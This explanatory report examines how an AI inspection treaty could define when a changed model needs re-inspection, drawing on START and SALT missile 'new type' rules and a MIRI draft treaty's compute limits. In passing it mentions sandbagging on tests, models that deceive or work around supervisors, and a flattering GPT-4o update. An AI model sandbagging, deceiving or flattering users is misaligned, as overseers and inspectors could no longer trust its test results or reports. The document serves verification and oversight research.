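# Defining a new AI model generation for treaty inspections

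## What a treaty inspection would cover and how AI models change

An AI inspection treaty would be an agreement under which states let one another examine the AI models they build, roughly as arms-control treaties have let inspectors count missiles. No such treaty exists. An inspector's findings would apply to the model as it was on the day of the inspection. Afterward, the developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools, or uses it to teach a smaller model, so a few months later people may be using something that no inspector has examined. The treaty would therefore need to define when a changed model must be inspected again. The way developers build and alter models creates no boundaries between generations that the treaty could adopt, even though developers and journalists speak of "generations" of models.

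*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. It calls the two parties the Prover and the Verifier. In a model inspection, the Prover is the declaring state, which reports its own models, and the Verifier is the inspecting state, which is entitled to check them. In a treaty between equals, each state would have both roles.

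Satellites and intelligence services can track the broad features of another state's AI effort, such as its spending on chips and power supply, but Harack and colleagues point out that neither can reliably observe the computations inside a data centre. An inspecting state would therefore learn of most changes to a model from the declaring state's reports, and the treaty's definition of a new model would determine what those reports had to contain. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

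### How developers make and alter a model

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the fixed plan for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program repeatedly runs the model on a sample, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size.

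Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text from trillions of examples. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). For simple designs, they commonly estimate it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments and then by six, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Pretraining changes every weight but usually leaves the architecture as it was designed.

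During the training run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Saving a checkpoint doesn't change the model, but two checkpoints from the same run have different weights and can differ considerably in ability. The developer may release a late checkpoint, return to an earlier one if something goes wrong, or build two products from the same one. A model's history therefore looks more like a branching tree than a line of successive versions, and an inspector who has examined one branch knows little about the models on another.

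Post-training covers all training after pretraining that changes the weights. A freshly pretrained model only continues text; post-training trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The architecture, the number of weights and much of the knowledge from pretraining normally stay the same, but how the model uses that knowledge can change a great deal.

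A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing one further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This can take very little compute. By the same rule of thumb, training the 100-billion-weight model on 10 million fragments takes about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the original run. Some methods leave the original weights untouched and train a small add-on, called an adapter. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, a typical adapter adds two tables of 10,000 by 8, which is 160,000 new numbers beside 100 million old ones. Because the original file is unchanged, an inspector who computed its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, would get the same result as before, although the model in use now behaves differently.

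In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which does not change. The student has its own weights, often a different architecture and usually a smaller size, yet it acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Under a rule that traced descent by comparing weights, inspectors could easily find no relation between the two.

A model can also become more capable without further training if its scaffold changes. A scaffold is the software around a model, including its tools, its memory and the control loops that call it repeatedly. A model that fails programming tasks when it answers in one go can finish some of them when a loop runs its code, returns the error messages and prompts it to try again, though its weights, architecture and hash stay the same.

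With continual updating, the developer changes the weights repeatedly while the model is in use. The architecture and product name may stay the same for a year, but there is no finished version for inspectors to examine, and any copy set aside for inspection soon becomes outdated.

### Names and definitions

Developers' version numbers would be a poor way for a treaty to define a new model generation. In February 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far. In April it released GPT-4.1, which had a lower number and a much lower price. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 equalled or beat GPT-4.5 on many important abilities, and in July it withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for software developers. GPT-5 followed in August. That name covered several models and a router, a program that picks one of them for each request. Epoch AI, a research group,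 estimated that GPT-5 had taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI revised GPT-4o several times without renaming it, and an update in late April 2025 made it flatter users so much that the company reversed the change within days. An inspector who relied on version names would have had no reason to inspect any of these revisions. Developers also chose these names with no treaty in force. If a new name triggered an inspection, a developer would have a strong incentive to keep the old one.

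Law and technical standards contain no agreed definition of an "AI model". For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of those 43 define a model only as part of a system, or define a special type, such as the general-purpose model, without defining "model" itself. Most of the definitions in regulations and standards go back to a few sources, chiefly a well-known textbook and a 2019 OECD document, so different laws often share the same ambiguity.

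Sun and colleagues also found that the definitions differ on what kind of thing a model is. Some define it as an artefact produced by training, with weights and an architecture. Others define it as a representation of something in the outside world, which fits current language models poorly. Only the first idea is of much use to inspectors, because they can copy, hash and test a file, whereas nobody can say where one representation of the world ends and the next begins. In the definition Sun and colleagues propose, which follows the first idea, a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

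Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the boundary between a model and the system built around it. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had led the model to produce the material. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, told regulators that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although Sun and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to privacy law. Under a treaty, adding a new scaffold or search tool would count as a change if the parties had agreed to inspect systems, but not if they had agreed to inspect only models in the narrow sense, however much the addition contributed.

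### What inspectors would look for, and when they would return

An inspection can serve two purposes, and a change to a model may matter for only one of them. The inspecting state may want to know what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a defended computer network or give real help to someone designing a pathogen. Or it may want to know how the model tends to act when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives its users or works around the people supervising it.

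Evidence about capability also differs from evidence about disposition. Completing a hard task proves that a model can do it, but a failure may be due to a lack of ability, a poor scaffold, or sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems of model evaluation. Inspectors can measure a disposition only as how often the model behaves a certain way in the situations they thought to test.

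The GPT-4o update of April 2025 mainly changed the model's disposition. OpenAI's standard pre-release tests had looked good, but there were problems with how the model treated people. A better scaffold can greatly increase a model's ability without changing its weights or the tendencies they acquired in training. Those tendencies may still have new effects. For example, a model prone to deception can send deceptive emails only once it has access to email. Ability would matter most for a treaty about the military balance. A treaty meant to keep models under human control would need to cover both ability and disposition, and a re-inspection rule based on ability alone would miss changes in disposition.

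Most proposals for such a rule use one of three triggers. A compute trigger requires re-inspection when training computation passes a set amount, as in one draft treaty on superintelligence. A capability trigger requires it when measured ability rises by a set amount over that of an earlier model, called the baseline. The waiting-period proposals of late 2026 take a similar approach. An identity trigger requires re-inspection, or at least registration, whenever the model's weights differ from those on file.

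Any of these triggers will miss some changes that matter and prompt some unnecessary inspections. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it costs less to run. This changes the hash completely but the behaviour hardly at all, so a strict identity trigger prompts an inspection that isn't needed. Identity and compute triggers both miss a new scaffold. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that better algorithms may rapidly increase the ability developers can get from a given amount of computation. If that happens, a compute trigger fixed today will miss more changes each year.

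Lowering a threshold catches more of the changes that matter but also leads to more needless inspections. Each needless inspection takes up inspectors' time and reveals something about the declaring state's models and data centres to a rival, with no benefit in return. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which states believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less safe.

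Missed changes are harder to tolerate because some will be deliberate, since the declaring state knows the rule and can plan around it. Suppose a treaty requires re-inspection when a score rises by 10 per cent over the previous version. Ten updates of 9 per cent each would never trigger re-inspection, but together they would multiply the score by about 2.4. Comparing each version with the last inspected model closes that gap, though the state still has some influence over which tests its model does well on.

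### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two states whose participation would matter most, have begun to talk about AI but not about inspecting models. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week produced a plan for a further round of dialogue in November, on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to both Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet.

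The summit closed without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted. An Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), also found no major breakthroughs, though it quoted a Beijing analyst who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations more durable. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would notify the other about. This is the most important gap for inspections, because any declaration system starts with a duty to notify.

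Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump argued that rules on AI might slow innovation, while Xi wanted humans to keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work in practice.

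The understanding also governs the use of AI, not the models themselves. A state could keep it or break it with the same weights, so examining them would not show whether the state had complied. The understanding also concerns AI-enabled weapons, the area Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. They rate the prospects for checking rules on such weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work.

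The United States and China kept competing during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, according to AsiaOne, they will probably discuss import duties and the future of their tariff truce.

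## How the START treaty defined a new type of missile

The closest precedent for such a rule comes from nuclear arms control. American and Soviet negotiators had to decide when a modified missile counted as a new type, and they set the thresholds as percentages. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited long-range missiles and bombers. The US Senate never ratified it, but for several years both governments pledged to observe it. START I, signed in July 1991, cut the same forces and lasted until December 2009. Both treaties used the term "new type", but while a state usually wanted to keep its missiles from being classed that way under SALT II, it could want the classification under START I.

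The definitions covered ICBMs, which are land-based missiles that fly more than 5,500 kilometres, and SLBMs, which are launched from submarines. Most of these missiles have several stages, which are sections with their own engines that burn in turn and drop away. Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can send toward its targets, including the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. Each warhead travels in a reentry vehicle, a shell that survives the fall back through the atmosphere.

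### The criteria

The US government's commentary on START I, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, gives the criteria for a new type of missile and the reasons for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) reprints the SALT II rules. Under both treaties, a missile counted as new if it differed enough in just one respect.

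| | SALT II | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any difference | Any difference |
| Propellant of any stage | Liquid instead of solid, or the reverse | Liquid instead of solid, or the reverse |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | At least 10% |
| Length | More than 5% | At least 10%, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5%, at the widest point | At least 5%, for the first stage |
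| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of at least 21%, together with a change of at least 5% in first-stage length |
| Compared with | ICBMs flight-tested by May 1979 | Every type already declared |

To count as a new type under START I, a missile had to differ from every older type, but not always in the same respect. It could differ from one in its number of stages, from another in propellant and from a third in diameter. The throw-weight test was stricter, because both of its conditions had to be met in comparison with the same older missile. Throw-weight also had to increase, while the other measurements could rise or fall.

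A hypothetical missile weighs 100 tonnes, is 20 metres long without its front section and has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. Its first stage is 8 metres long and 2 metres wide. After a redesign, it weighs 109 tonnes, is 21.8 metres long and has a throw-weight of 1,300 kilograms, with a first stage 8.3 metres long and 2.08 metres wide. It can now deliver 30 per cent more, but it is still the old type under START I. Its launch weight and length have each grown by 9 per cent and its first-stage diameter by 4 per cent, all below the treaty's thresholds. The increase in throw-weight does not count because the first stage is less than 5 per cent longer. Under SALT II, the redesigned missile would have been a new type on three counts.

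START I required a country to declare a missile a "variant" of an existing type if one of its dimensions differed by more than 3 per cent but the missile did not meet the criteria for a new type. The other side therefore learned of the change even though the missile still counted as the existing type.

### Who wanted the label

START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, even if it carried fewer, and the owner could not flight-test the type with more. A new type was not bound by the old type's number and received its own, normally the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test.

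A state could gain a lot by having a missile counted as a new type. Suppose an existing type counts for ten warheads, and a state builds 100 missiles of a version that carries three. They would use up 1,000 of the 6,000 warheads the treaty allows if they counted as the old type, but only 300 if they counted as a new one. START I let the parties lower the warhead number for only a few existing types, such as the Soviet SS-N-18, which went from seven to three.

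This is why, according to the US commentary, the negotiators wanted a state to go through significant engineering work and flight-testing before it could claim a new type. The commentary refers to missiles not being "entitled" to the status. An old ICBM moved into a submarine, for example, remained the same type and then counted as both an ICBM and an SLBM.

The negotiators also made it hard to claim an artificially low number of warheads. A new type with a single reentry vehicle, or with a multiple-warhead front section of an existing design, had to count for at least as many warheads as 40 per cent of its throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle, rounded down. If a missile throws 1,000 kilograms and the reentry vehicle weighs 150, 400/150 is about 2.7, so the missile counts for at least two warheads even if its owner has only tested it with one.

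SALT II, by contrast, allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, so any other changed missile had to pass as a modernisation. The Carter administration first tried to ban all modifications, including changes to guidance systems, but dropped the idea, partly because the Defense Department had modernisation plans of its own. In 1978 the negotiators settled on a threshold of 5 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller changes would have been hard to detect by aerial photography and remote monitoring, so the figure reflected the limits of the instruments at least as much as any judgement about how much change was dangerous.

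### The SS-25 dispute

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with ten warheads, and declared it as its one permitted new type. On 8 February 1983 it used the same site to test a three-stage, solid-fuel missile with one warhead. The United States called this missile the SS-25 and considered it a second, forbidden new type. The Soviet Union replied that it was a modernised SS-13, a three-stage, solid-fuel missile from the 1960s of which only 60 had been deployed. In a statement that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, the Soviet government insisted that no second new type existed.

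The SS-25 and the SS-13 had the same number of stages and the same kind of fuel, so whether the SS-25 counted as a new type depended on the percentage differences between them. Timbie (1985), in *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, an internal State Department memorandum, attributed the American objection to the difference in throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later said that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted margin. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reported the reply of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. The Soviet government didn't disclose its missiles' specifications, so there was no Soviet figure to compare with the American one.

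A later missile guide from the Federation of American Scientists lists the SS-25's throw-weight as 1,000 kilograms. If that was 50 per cent more than the SS-13's, the SS-13's was about 670 kilograms, but it would have had to be at least 950 for the SS-25 to pass as a modernisation. If the American errors were split equally between the two missiles, the SS-13's true throw-weight was about 20 per cent above the American estimate, and the estimate for the SS-25 was about 20 per cent above the true figure. Errors that large, both exaggerating the gap, seem unlikely but not absurd given how little the United States knew about the older missile.

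American agencies never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch weight or throw-weight, because the Soviet Union tested it in the mid-1960s, when surveillance was poorer. SALT II made this worse by fixing the baseline at a missile's twenty-fifth launch, or at its last launch before deployment if that came sooner. A fixed baseline prevents a state from moving far from the original design through a series of small changes, but it tied the SS-13 to values from a period when American agencies could not measure them well. Data on the SS-25 were also incomplete, because the Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry, the data a test missile radios to the ground, and the American surveillance ships near the impact area were reportedly out of action during at least one flight.

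In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists concluded that the missile could not count as a violation without proof of a difference of more than 5 per cent, though it granted that the Soviet Union had broken the spirit of the rule. It also thought Soviet negotiators had probably planned the manoeuvre. After the parties agreed on 5 per cent, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed limiting only increases in size, which would have left the Soviet Union free to develop smaller missiles. The Federation thought SALT II should have named the missiles that each side could modernise.

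Some analysts quoted in Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* also saw a loophole in the definition. Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, disagreed. He thought the treaty was clear and the uncertainty lay in the evidence. He had the stronger argument about the percentages, because tighter wording would not have helped anyone determine what an SS-13 weighed in 1965. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact* quotes Paul Nitze, a senior American arms-control adviser, as saying that the SS-25 "doesn't look anything like the SS-13", but appearance was not one of the criteria.

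One provision of SALT II limited what Moscow could gain by calling the missile an existing type. If an existing type carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that the owner couldn't quickly add more warheads. American intelligence put the SS-25's share at 40 to 50 per cent. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) found that the missile was a forbidden new type and that, even if it was an existing type, it broke the half-weight rule. Moscow replied that the true share was above 50 per cent and implied that a lighter instrument package had taken the reentry vehicle's place in the tests.

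The two governments never agreed on an answer. By June 1986, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had counted 72 SS-25s in the field, and Reagan had announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits, citing Soviet violations. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) left out SALT II because the United States had put that treaty "behind us".

### What a new type set in motion

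START I dealt with the shortage of facts that had made the SS-25 dispute impossible to settle. The two sides exchanged technical data on every missile type before they signed. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, each had to update all of this data every six months and report many individual changes within five days. Each also had to exhibit its missiles, including any future types, so that the other side's inspectors could measure them. Inspectors could make up to 15 visits a year to check the updated data, and resident inspectors watched what left certain missile plants.

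Either side could later challenge the data the other had listed, except for the starting warhead counts and throw-weights of existing types, which the parties had agreed. If a state claimed a new type based on launch weight, the other side had the right to weigh both the old missile and the new one, or to determine their weights by another agreed method. A state claiming a new type based on throw-weight had to demonstrate the increase in flight. If the parties disagreed about a new type's throw-weight, the declared figure stood until their joint commission settled the matter, which favoured the declaring state in the meantime. Checking lengths also took further work. A Defense Department list of later START agreements includes extra procedures for confirming the dimensions of SLBM first stages.

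Measurement also depended on telling similar items apart. START I required certain items, such as launch canisters, mobile launchers and different classes of bomber, to be "distinguishable". Their functional and external differences, taken together, had to be observable by satellites and other remote means or, if those were inconclusive, visible during an inspection. At least some of the differences had to affect how the item worked, so a different coat of paint was not enough. The owner chose the distinguishing features and showed them at an exhibition. If the other side was not convinced, it could raise the matter in the joint commission.

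A new type of missile did not count toward the main limits immediately. It was a "prototype" until its owner had flight-tested more than 20 of the missiles or deployed a launcher for them, or until warheads or throw-weight had been attributed to the type. This gave engineers time to change the design or cancel it. The American Small ICBM, better known as Midgetman, was a prototype when the parties signed START I. A few years earlier, a Soviet diplomat had cited it as proof that the Americans were planning a second new type of their own.

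A country could also declare a missile's data in stages. The exchanged data first listed the dimensions and weight of Russia's Bulava, an SLBM. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Bulava has six warheads* (2006) reports that the January 2006 edition added a throw-weight of 1,150 kilograms and a count of six warheads. Russia noted that flight tests still had to confirm the throw-weight.

New START, which followed in 2010, made the "new type" label much less useful because it counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile. A missile with three warheads counted for three whether its type was old or new, so a state could not lower its warhead count by claiming a new type. The treaty still sorted missiles into types, and its definitions were meant to cover modernised replacements, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary for the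 US Senate. A new missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, and the owner had to give 48 hours' notice of its departure if it used solid fuel.

Bombers were an exception because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. Instead, the parties counted each deployed bomber as one warhead. New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia declared its participation suspended (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

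### How far the analogy holds

Copying START's criteria would not work for AI models. A missile's performance is tied to its size and fuel, so a few measurements reveal much about what it can do. The nearest equivalents for a model are its architecture and number of weights, and a rule based on those would miss changes made by months of reinforcement learning.

Missile tests were also hard to hide. Each flight crossed thousands of kilometres in view of radars and ships, and a programme usually needed years of tests. AI training, by contrast, happens inside data centres, out of satellites' view, and a developer can produce many fine-tunes in the time it takes to prepare one missile launch.

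The same incentives apply to AI. If "new" means another inspection and perhaps a delay before release, developers and their governments will do what Moscow did with the SS-25 and call each model an update. If the label instead freed a model from restrictions that inspectors had placed on its predecessor, the same governments would call even minor updates new. START I could set a high threshold, a throw-weight test with two conditions, because states wanted the label and had to meet the test to get it. A re-inspection rule for AI would give states a reason to avoid the label, which argues for a lower threshold and several criteria, any one of which would be enough to make a model new. The half-weight rule suggests also attaching a duty to the claim that nothing important has changed. A state that declared an update minor could be required to let inspectors rerun a fixed set of tests and to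 show that the scores had stayed within a margin.

AI inspectors could have better baselines than the Americans had for the SS-13. A developer can keep an exact copy of the inspected model, and a hash can later show that nobody has altered it. When better tests appear, inspectors can run them on both the old model and the new one, which was impossible with a missile flight from 1965. The treaty would have to require the copy at the first inspection, and the right to run it, because a state has little reason to hand over a useful baseline once a dispute has begun. Sandbagging would remain a problem, and a 5 per cent rule would be of little use if rewriting the instructions changed a model's score by 10 per cent.

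Two less famous START rules may be more useful for an AI treaty than the new-type definition. The first concerned bombers. Any bomber whose area seen from overhead exceeded 310 square metres counted as a heavy bomber unless its owner could satisfy the other side that it lacked the relevant range and cruise missiles. The measurement was crude, but it put the burden of proof on the state that had the facts. An AI treaty could likewise treat a changed model as new until the declaring state showed otherwise, which would remove the advantage of prolonging a dispute while the model was already in use.

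Under the other rule, one launch from a mobile launcher, or a declaration, was enough for START I to class a whole type of missile as one for mobile launchers. The treaty therefore classed every American Peacekeeper missile that way, even though all of them sat in fixed silos. The equivalent for AI would be to treat a dangerous ability found in one fine-tune as an ability of every model built on the same weights. This would cover many harmless models, but inspectors would not have to find the ability separately in each one.

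The prototype rule would work poorly for AI models. A missile on its fifteenth test flight adds little to a country's forces, so leaving it out of the count did little harm, and the other side could count the flights as they approached 20. An AI model can write software, search for security flaws or help train its successor as soon as it runs, well before any release and without a launch that others could observe.

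## Training-compute limits in a draft treaty on superintelligence

START's negotiators defined missile types by number of stages, length and weight because inspectors could measure them. The most detailed treaty text for AI relies on another measurable quantity, the computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and want governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

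Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and adjust the technical limits, and either country could veto its decisions.

### What the draft bans and monitors

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. States must report runs above 10^22 before they start, but developers may do smaller runs without reporting them. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team estimates that a run at the 10^24 limit would cost around a million dollars.

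A report on a monitored run would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Either country could therefore block a run by not responding. During the run, the Technical Body could ask for checkpoints and order a pause. Another version of the text, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats a run as approved if the inspecting agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. Under that version, a run could start because the agency was too busy to reply.

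These rules ban or monitor training, but they do not specify when an inspected model must be inspected again. The closest provision, Article XIII, lets the Technical Body test models produced by declared training. The Body would use the results to decide whether the limits needed changing, but the article does not restrict a model's use based on them.

The same thresholds could serve as compute triggers if crossing one led to a new inspection instead of a ban. Because the triggers would apply to training runs, negotiators would have to agree on where a run ends instead of what a model is or where one generation ends. Defining the end of a run is nearly as hard.

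### Existing models and prompting

Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so nobody could have enforced a ban on their use. The draft therefore lets people keep using models that predate the treaty and restricts only further training. This training counts as post-training and falls under the limit of 10^23 FLOP. For example, a developer could not resume an old pretraining run and claim the higher limit for a new model.

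The drafters accepted this exemption partly because they judged, in August 2025, that running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. A later treaty with the same exemption would exempt whatever stronger models existed by then. The drafters also warn that rules on training are no longer enough once a model can cause catastrophic harm in use. A re-inspection treaty could not copy the exemption, because inspectors would have no baseline to count from unless they first inspected every existing model the treaty covered.

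The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" covers architectures, data and training algorithms. It excludes methods that do not change a trained model's weights, such as prompting (writing better instructions for the model). This follows from the decision to control training. A prompt uses no training computation, and anyone with access to a model can write one, so inspectors could police prompts only by watching how people use models. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring more invasive than controls on training.

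The draft treaty's commentary on Article XIII notes that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on an important test, and says the Technical Body should track such discoveries. The FLOP limits would miss these gains if they were used to trigger re-inspection.

### Splitting a run

A developer could stay below the limit of 10^23 FLOP per run by splitting post-training into several runs. Putting 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP into an inspected model in a single run would exceed the limit more than 13 times over. The developer could reach the same total with 15 runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the checkpoint saved at the end of the previous one. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. At the speed its commentary assumes, 1,000 H100s would finish each run in about 25 hours and the whole series in 16 days. If the developer also saves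 the training program's internal state between runs, the final weights could be the same as those from one long run.

The draft applies its limit to each run separately. Article IV bans "any post-training run exceeding" the limit, and the definitions don't add successive runs together. The drafters may have had totals in mind, since their commentary refers to "the total operations used to train an AI". A negotiator could also argue that fifteen runs under one plan form a single "computational process", the phrase that defines a training run. But a state accused of cheating would reply that it had kept every run below the limit, and the wording of Article IV would support it. Article V forbids states to break up a cluster of chips to escape monitoring, but Article IV has no matching rule against splitting up training.

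Under the draft, the developer would have to report all fifteen runs, because each is above 10^22 FLOP. Each run would also need approval from inspectors, who could refuse one partway through the series. This protection depends on the inspectors' judgement, and a developer could avoid it by using smaller runs. A total of 150 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP would use the same amount of compute, and the draft would not require the developer to report any of them.

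Cumulative counting would close this gap. A treaty could require re-inspection once all training since the last inspection exceeded 10^23 FLOP. The second of the fifteen runs would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and trigger an inspection, as would every second run after it, making seven inspections in all, compared with none under per-run counting. If the count did not restart after each inspection, every run from the second onward would trigger one, so even a tiny update to a heavily trained model would need an inspection.

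A cumulative rule would also have to cover branches. A developer could train fifteen copies of the inspected model separately, with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, and then average their weights into one model. No single branch would exceed the limit, so the rule would have to count all the training that went into the merged weights. It would also have to specify whether a student model's count includes any of its teacher's, since distillation can transfer abilities with less compute than the teacher's training took.

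States would also argue about what to count. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation can go into generating the model's attempts at a task rather than adjusting its weights, and the draft has no explicit rule for this. It does have a rule for 8-bit arithmetic, which some chips can do twice as fast as 16-bit. A developer might want to count each 8-bit operation as half an operation, but the draft uses either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit would not lower the count.

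Neither way of counting would catch a change that needs little computation. For example, a developer could repeat a fine-tune of 6 × 10^18 FLOP more than 16,000 times before reaching 10^23 FLOP. A limit set as a share of the original training compute, such as the one-third threshold in EU guidance, would have the same weakness.

### The case for counting computation

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability. They chose to limit training compute, measured in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do, and once it is trained, it may be too late to contain. A developer can estimate the compute before training begins, which makes the limit hard to cross by accident and lets inspectors arrive before the run ends. MIRI's Technical Governance Team adds that outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. A capability test needs at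 least a partly trained model, and a state can influence the result through sandbagging.

The importance of early warning for re-inspection depends on when a changed model becomes dangerous. If the danger starts with public release, inspectors can wait for the finished model and test it. If it starts when the developer uses the model internally, for example to design its successor, inspectors need to know before training ends. The second possibility is the best reason to keep a compute trigger even in a treaty that relies mainly on tests.

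Regulators already use compute thresholds to identify models of potential concern, as Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, calls them one of the best current options for deciding which models need further scrutiny. Using thresholds as this kind of filter is closer to a re-inspection trigger than MIRI's ban is. But the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to experts and also consulted the public, found participants divided over what role training-compute thresholds should play.

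### Checking a declared run

Inspectors who receive a report of a training run have to establish that it happened as described and that the chips did no other training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors verify the entries and work out whether the remaining chip time would have been enough for a forbidden run.

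One way to verify an entry is to repeat part of the training it describes. The developer hands over the training code, two successive checkpoints and the data used between them. Inspectors load the first checkpoint, run the code on the data and check whether this produces the second. Because the code, data and weights are valuable secrets, this has to happen in a data centre that both states trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult to achieve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of check is also an unsolved problem.

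Lower limits require more exact accounting of chip time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 per cent of that time, a run of 10^23 about 0.4 per cent and a run of 10^22 about 0.04 per cent. Inspectors who could explain 99 per cent of the chips' time could therefore rule out a run at the draft's upper limit but not one at its post-training limit. Failed jobs, maintenance or a secret fine-tune could easily account for the unexplained 1 per cent.

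Baker and colleagues propose verifying compliance with six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that record their work, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle be enough to verify compliance, so using several would give some protection if one failed. States could start using the last three with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress on them.

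Their proposals are also meant for activity on thousands of chips over several months, but the fifteen runs above need 1,000 chips for 16 days. Methods that are good at catching a secret pretraining run may not catch post-training, which is the more common way to change a model that inspectors have already seen.

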